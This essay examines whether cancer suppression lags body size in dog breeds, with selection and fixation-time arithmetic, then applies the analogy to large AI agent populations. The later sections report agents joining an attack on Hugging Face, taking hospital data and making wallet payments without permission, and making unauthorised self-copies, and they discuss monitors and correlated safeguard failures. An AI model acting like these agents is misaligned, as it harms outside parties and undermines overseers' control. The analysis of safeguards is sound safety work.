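Modern breeds fall into families that differ in health. Nunney found consistently high cancer shares in terriers. *Lifespan of companion dogs seen in three independent primary care veterinary clinics* reports that dogs of "Mountain" ancestry, which include Bernese mountain dogs, live less long than others even after adjustment for weight. McMillan, Bielby and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of companion dog breeds*, studied 584,734 British dogs and also found that lifespan depends on a breed's ancestry. Treating all modern breeds as equally related ignores these family differences and probably makes the results look more certain than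 they are.

The method also estimates how strongly relatives resemble each other, on a scale where zero means that the tree makes no difference. The estimate was zero in all three tests, so the cancer calculation treated the breeds as unrelated. It is therefore hard to see why the tree should, as da Silva suggests, make three ancient breeds more informative than they look.

In the preprint version, da Silva explains that the method starts by assuming traits drift up and down at random. But breeders pushed size in particular directions, often very quickly. The software can adjust for some departures from random drift, and in its analysis of lifespan, most of the change happened recently, around the time breeds separated.

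The sample was also smaller than the count of 104 modern breeds suggests. The published statistics imply that the lifespan test used 68 breeds in total and the cancer test used 64.

The main difficulty is that modern European breeds share much of their history, and a better tree wouldn't change that. Anything else that happened to their common ancestors, such as selection for fast growth, could make them differ from ancient breeds. But the ancient breeds come from several separate lineages in Africa, Asia, the Arctic and Oceania, so an advantage they all shared would be harder to explain by one accident of ancestry. To use these lineages as separate evidence, da Silva would need comparable data from each.

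### Whether breeders select against cancer

By 2024, Nunney had proposed a different explanation for why suppression hasn't changed. Breeders usually choose dogs while they are young, before most cancers appear, and they aren't trying to reduce cancer. Large breeds might therefore keep their high cancer risk no matter how long they exist. This fits the finding that no breed has significantly less cancer than its size predicts.

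Scottish deerhounds are Nunney's main example. Inherited differences account for about 69% of the variation in their risk of osteosarcoma, so selection against the disease should work well. But most cases appear after the age of seven, when most breeding dogs have already had their puppies.

Da Silva replies that cancer already kills many dogs during their breeding years, which mostly run from two to six. Across 82 American breeds, cancer caused an average of 12% of deaths at age two, 34% at age six, and a peak of 41% at age ten.

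But the 34% is a share of deaths, and a dog's risk of dying of cancer is much lower. In the survival figures da Silva used for giant breeds, about 7% of dogs alive at five die before they are six. If cancer causes a third of those deaths, it kills a little over 2% of the dogs that year. Based on its average share of deaths at each age, cancer would kill about 3.6% of two-year-old giant dogs before they turned six. That is enough for some selection, but far less than if cancer killed 34% of them.

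Da Silva also calculated how much a giant breed would gain from better suppression. The calculation multiplies the chance that a dog is alive at each age by the expected number of puppies at that age, then adds the results for ages two to six:

| Age | Giant: alive | Giant: puppies per year | Large: alive | Large: puppies per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.2% | 8.8 | 98.2% | 8.3 |
| 3 | 94.9% | 9.0 | 97.5% | 8.5 |
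| 4 | 93.6% | 8.5 | 96.8% | 8.3 |
| 5 | 89.1% | 7.5 | 95.0% | 8.3 |
| 6 | 83.2% | 6.3 | 93.6% | 7.8 |

A giant dog has a total of 36.8 puppies, and a large dog has 39.6. If better cancer suppression could give a giant breed the survival and litters of a large breed, each dog would have 2.84 more puppies. Dividing 2.84 by 36.8 gives a selection coefficient of 0.08, an 8% reproductive advantage, which Da Silva calls moderately strong selection.

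The calculation overstates the benefit of cancer suppression. Giant dogs also die of heart disease, stomach problems and other causes, but da Silva attributes the whole survival gap to cancer. The calculated advantage also includes the large breeds' bigger litters at ages five and six, although under the hypothesis suppression makes litters smaller. If giant dogs kept their own litter sizes and gained only the large breeds' better survival, the advantage would be about 5%.

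If cancer accounted for a third of the survival gap, better suppression would add only about 1.6%. If suppression also caused the large breeds' smaller litters at ages two to four, that would mean a loss of about 3%, and cancer would have to account for about two-thirds of the survival gap for the gain to match it. Cancer might account for that much in some giant breeds, and the true loss could be smaller, but the table doesn't establish that selection favours more suppression.

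The calculation also treats every dog as a breeding dog. Many pets never have puppies, and a few males father a large proportion of each breed. A breeder who chooses a champion for its looks may spread that dog's genes widely whatever its inherited risk of cancer. This makes selection against cancer weaker and less reliable.

### Chance in small breeds

Even a helpful variant can disappear by chance, especially in a small population. Biologists measure the strength of chance with the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would change gene frequencies as fast as in the real one. Selection usually outweighs chance if the variant's advantage is greater than 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. Da Silva used N = 100, which gives a threshold of 0.005, well below 0.08.

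The effective size of 100 comes from *Trends in genetic diversity for all Kennel Club registered pedigree dog breeds* (Lewis, Abhayaratne and Blott, 2015). It is a reasonable middle value, but breeds in Britain ranged from 24 for the Manchester terrier to 919 for the borzoi. Of the 116 breeds with a usable estimate, 68 were below 100 and 29 were below 50. The threshold is 1% at an effective size of 50 and about 2% at 24, so an advantage of 1.6% would have little effect in the smallest breeds.

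These estimates cover 1980 to 2014, including a period of heavy inbreeding in the 1980s and 1990s. Breeds may have had larger effective populations when they began. *Whole-genome sequence, SNP chips and pedigree structure* gives effective population sizes of 75 to 430 when the American Kennel Club recognised each breed.

### How long a new defence would take

A standard approximation gives the time that a new variant needs to spread through a population:

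generations ≈ 2 ln(2N)/s

Here s is the advantage from carrying one copy of a new variant. A population of N dogs has 2N copies of each gene, so the variant begins as one copy among 2N. Selection multiplies the ratio of copies with the variant to copies without it by about e^s in each generation. That ratio has to rise from about 1/(2N) to about 2N, a (2N)²-fold increase that takes 2 ln(2N)/s generations.

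If N is 100 and s is 0.08, the variant takes about 2 ln(200)/0.08, or 132, generations to spread. Lewis and colleagues report an average generation of 3.88 years in British pedigree dogs, so spreading would take about 510 years. Two hundred years of breeding is only about 52 generations.

The table repeats the calculation for the weaker advantages above. It also shows how common the variant would be after 200 years, depending on whether it began as a single new copy or already made up 10% of copies.

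| Advantage of one copy | Time for a new variant to spread | After 200 years, from one copy | After 200 years, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (da Silva's estimate) | 132 generations, 510 years | 24% | 88% |
| 0.05 (survival gap only) | 212 generations, 820 years | 6% | 60% |
| 0.016 (a third of the survival gap) | 660 generations, 2,600 years | 1% | 20% |

The last row leaves out any harm to reproduction. It also overstates the time somewhat, because chance matters more when selection is weak. In the rare cases when a variant with no advantage spreads through a population of this size, it takes about 400 generations.

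If large breeds need new mutations to suppress cancer better, 200 years is too short even with da Silva's strong selection. But if useful variants were already fairly common when the breeds began, the same selection would have made them very common by now. Body size could change quickly partly because breeders had old variants to select, including the one near the gene for IGF-I. Nobody seems to know whether dogs have a similar supply of variants that suppress cancer.

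The comparison of ancient and modern breeds also depends on strong selection. Five hundred years is about 129 generations, just about enough for one new variant to spread if the selection coefficient, s, is 0.08. If s is 0.016, most breeds with a 500-year history would not have had time to evolve suppression either, and da Silva's test would find little difference between the two groups. Lineages that separated thousands of years ago would have had more time.

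These times assume that one variant is enough, that its advantage and the population size stay constant, that breeders don't bring it in from another breed, and that one copy gives the full advantage in the table. If each copy gave half of the 8% advantage, the variant would take about 265 generations, or just over 1,000 years. The formula also covers only variants that survive their first few generations. With an advantage of 8%, about 85% of new variants would disappear by chance, so the breed might have to wait for the mutation to occur several times.

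Lag and Nunney's explanation are compatible, because weak selection makes a lag longer and, if it is weak enough, suppression may never catch up. The history of dog breeding is short enough for lag to be plausible, but the evidence doesn't yet show that a lack of time is the problem in large breeds. Breeders could test this by choosing parents from families with little early cancer. If cancer then fell within a few generations, the necessary variants must already have existed, and the lack of selection would have been the main obstacle.

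### The rise in human height

People have also become taller recently. Average European height rose by roughly 10 cm during the 20th century, too fast for the change to be mainly genetic. Better food and fewer childhood infections probably account for most of the increase.

The cell-number formula predicts how the increase in height affects cancer risk. If average height rose from 152 to 162 cm in women and from 165 to 175 cm in men, women would have about 14% more cells and men about 12% more. These figures are close to the 10% to 15% increase in cancer that Million Women Study researchers attributed to the change in height. The researchers based that estimate on the difference in cancer risk between tall and short women, which they applied to the change in height over time, so it isn't independent evidence of lag.

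A century is only about four human generations, too few for selection to have noticeably improved cancer suppression. In that sense, suppression lags behind body size in human populations that grew taller, but the lag is small compared with that in a giant dog breed, which may have twice as many cells as its wolf ancestors.

The extra cancer risk in taller people would also take a very long time to disappear. Suppose that 1% of people died of cancer before they had finished having children, and that greater height raised that risk by 13%. A variant that exactly cancelled the increase would give a selective advantage of at most 0.0013. With an effective population size of 10,000, the formula gives about 15,000 generations, or 380,000 years at 25 years per generation. The 1% is invented, and modern treatment would make selection weaker.

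The size of the lag also depends on how tall people were while human cancer suppression evolved. If they were as tall as today's Europeans for much of that time, the recent rise in height would be partly a return to an earlier height. Suppression might then already suit bodies of this size, and the extra cancer would also be a return to an earlier level.

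## What this suggests about fast-growing populations of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work towards a goal with little human direction. Populations of agents can grow far faster than human height or the size of dog breeds, because a company that runs 100 agents can start another 10,000 within a day.

In the comparison with cancer, each agent stands for a cell and the whole population for the body. An agent that seriously misbehaves, for example by breaking into another company's computers, stands for a cancerous cell. Safeguards that prevent or stop such behaviour stand for cancer suppression. Safeguards that are good enough for a small population don't automatically become stronger when the population grows.

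A population of AI agents that grows a hundredfold with the same safeguards is like a tall person, who has more cells than a short person but no better defenses against cancer. Elephants evolved better defenses as their ancestors grew larger. The biology therefore suggests that growth is risky when safeguards don't improve with it, not that large populations are risky in themselves.

### Earlier comparisons

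Dan Hendrycks made an early version of the comparison in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Parts of a genome or an organism can work against the whole, and AI agents could do the same, so giving each agent a good goal isn't enough. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares cancer in detail with populations of self-copying agents. Cancer arises in bodies that already have many controls on cell division, and a cell line can spread even while it harms the body it depends on.

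Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, use the biologist Michael Levin's view that cancer cells have weaker links to the rest of the body than other cells do, but aren't more selfish. They argue that links between agents similarly weaken as populations grow, because each agent can observe a smaller share of the others. An agent that can check ten others covers about a tenth of a population of 100 but only a thousandth of a population of 10,000.

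Extending the comparison to Peto's paradox is an inference. It requires only the assumption that more agents with unchanged safeguards produce more failures, so it doesn't depend on the disputed evidence for lag in dogs.

### The arithmetic of growth

If each of N agents fails independently with probability p, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses an invented value for p, 1 in 100,000.

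| Agents | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one failure | Chance with one more safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the effect of adding an independent safeguard that misses 1 failure in 100. The safeguard divides p by 100, which offsets a hundredfold increase in the population. Two such safeguards would offset a ten-thousandfold increase. In the multistage model, each extra driver mutation a cell needs to become cancerous has the same kind of effect.

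Improving existing safeguards can have the same effect. If a failure has to get past four independent safeguards, cutting the miss rate of each by a factor of about 3.2 would offset a hundredfold growth in the number of agents, because 3.2^4 is about 100.

Some safeguards become weaker as a population grows. A team that can review the work of 100 agents a day can check all of a population of 100 but only 1% of a population of 10,000. Automated checks help, but they also create work for people. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, but warns that it can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. If such a system wrongly flagged 1 agent in 1,000, a population of a million would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and someone would have to separate them from ten real failures.

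### Scale and failures in 2026

Populations of thousands of agents already exist. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 10,000 agents worked on it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures of 88 hours and 2.7 million messages between agents, or about 270 per agent.

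Counting agents therefore underestimates the opportunities for failure. If the 1 in 100,000 chance of failure applied to each message rather than each agent, a run of this size would have about 27 failures on average instead of 0.1.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Most of the cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later, which is a long delay for populations that can grow a hundredfold in a day. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026).

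These counts show that serious failures happen, but they don't give a failure rate, which would require the number of agents that ran. They also can't show whether agents in larger populations fail more often.

### Experiments with more agents

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of the number of agents. The researchers had groups of AI agents cooperate on tasks, then doubled the group size to 20 and left the other settings unchanged. Most models completed more tasks in total, but their efficiency fell, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. The researchers suggest that agents struggled to keep up with requests from so many partners.

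This experiment measured coordination rather than misbehaviour, and its models are now old, but it shows that a group's performance can get worse as it grows even if no individual agent changes. A direct test of the caution would be to run the same agents with the same safeguards in groups of very different sizes and count serious failures.

### Failures that spread

The formula assumes that one failure doesn't cause another, but this wasn't true in the best-documented incident. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents separately on a difficult cybersecurity test. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 of them made contact with one another and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

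If 30,000 agents had each failed independently with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure would have been 26%. The real chance per agent must have been far higher, or the failures must have been linked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives evidence of both. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and they shared discoveries and adopted one another's goals.

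Cancer cells spread mainly by dividing, so behaviour that passes between existing agents is more like an infection. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes loss of control as an epidemic. Opportunities for this kind of spread can grow faster than the population, since 100 agents form 4,950 possible pairs and 10,000 agents form about 50 million.

A group of AI agents can cause harm even when each agent works as intended. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar point about capable agents with nearly identical, well-chosen goals. One agent's error can also pass to others and get worse at each step, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes.

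Cadotte's model is closer to cancer because its agents reproduce. It follows an authorised population, H, and the unauthorised copies, U, that it produces by accident:

- next H = aH
- next U = bU + cH

Here a is the growth of the authorised population per generation, b is the average number of successors each unauthorised copy leaves, and c is the number of new unauthorised copies per authorised agent. If b is below 1, every unauthorised line eventually dies out.

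Suppose 1,000 authorised agents double in number every generation (a = 2), b is 0.5 and c is 0.001. After ten generations there are about a million authorised agents and 683 unauthorised copies. The ratio of unauthorised to authorised agents settles at c/(a − b), or one unauthorised copy for every 1,500 authorised agents. The unauthorised population therefore grows as fast as the authorised one, even though each line of unauthorised copies is dying out. To stop the unauthorised population from growing, developers would have to lower c about as fast as the authorised population grows.

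### Safeguards can come before growth

Evolution improves cancer suppression only through births and deaths over many generations. Designers of AI agents can add safeguards before failures occur, and they can give a new safeguard to every agent at once. As Cadotte points out, designers can decide before deployment who may copy an agent, what the copies inherit and which resources they can use.

Designers can also borrow defences from biology. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares a limit on how long an agent may run with the limit on how often a cell can divide.

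There is evidence that error control can keep up with scale. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that completed a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per step, a system with no way to catch errors would almost certainly have failed. The error rate per step also stayed stable as the puzzle got larger. But serious misbehaviour is often harder to recognise than a mistake in a puzzle, where each step has a clear right answer.

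Larger populations need more testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 agent in 100,000 fails, a developer needs about 300,000 test runs without a failure. A population 100 times larger needs a failure rate 100 times lower for the same overall risk, and so about 30 million runs. Testing each safeguard separately takes far fewer runs. If a safeguard catches about 300 staged failures in a row, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. The developer can then multiply the miss rates of several safeguards, but only if the safeguards fail independently.

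Tests can also miss failures that, according to Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), appear only when models are used in the full range of real situations. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will run a dangerous program. This rules out a perfect test, but safeguards may still catch most failures.

The ability to act early helps only if developers use it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, notes that routine monitoring could have caught all of its cases if developers had applied it. OpenAI tightened isolation, internet access and monitoring after the July incident. That response was much faster than evolution, but the stronger safeguards came after the failure rather than before the number of agents grew.

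### Copies of one model can fail together

Cells in a body share their genes, but each has to collect its own driver mutations, so one cell turning cancerous is little evidence that another will. Agents that run on the same model share all of its weaknesses, so one unusual situation could make many of them fail at once.

In the extreme case, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that every agent fails, and otherwise none does. The chance of any failure is 0.001%, however many agents there are. With a million independent agents, it would be over 99.9%. The average number of failures among a million agents is ten in both cases, but when the failures are linked, all million agents fail at once. For copies of one model, the simple formula can greatly overstate how often something goes wrong and understate how bad it is when it does.

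*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) gives some evidence that models behave alike. Four agents each decided whether to use a resource that could serve only two of them. Random choices would overload it 31.25% of the time. Small models overloaded it 53.8% of the time and large ones 72.5%, which the researchers suggest may reflect correlated behaviour. Correlation alone can't explain the large models' rate, because agents that choose the resource half the time on average can overload it at most two-thirds of the time, however closely their choices match. The large models must also have chosen it more than half the time on average.

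Safeguards can also share weaknesses. If a new safeguard misses 1% of all failures but half of those that the existing safeguards miss, adding it only halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold. This is a realistic worry when one AI model checks another. Forlini reports that an automated grader didn't consistently mark the agent's behaviour as wrong in the hospital data case. In October, another of OpenAI's graders misbehaved.

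Using different kinds of safeguards should reduce this problem. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) recommends learning from immune systems, which combine several ways of recognising a threat. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) proposes building such defences into the agents, in addition to external filters and training. But if copies of the same model run all the defences, they may still miss the same failures.

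### One failed agent need not harm the whole

A cancerous cell does its damage by multiplying, but many agents can't copy themselves, and a failed one may do one harmful thing and stop. In another of OpenAI's cases, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. This was a serious failure, but it didn't lead other agents to steal.

Operators can also shut down a whole population and start again from a clean copy, which a body cannot do. And they can limit the damage each agent can cause. If no agent can spend more than £100, ten failures in a population of a million cost at most £1,000, and the near certainty of at least one failure matters little. The chance of at least one failure is the right measure only when a single failure would be intolerable.

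Agents could be worse than cancer in one respect. A cancer usually dies with its host, but Cadotte notes that agents can spread beyond the kinds of boundaries that confine body cells. Shutting down the original population would not stop any copies running on other people's computers.
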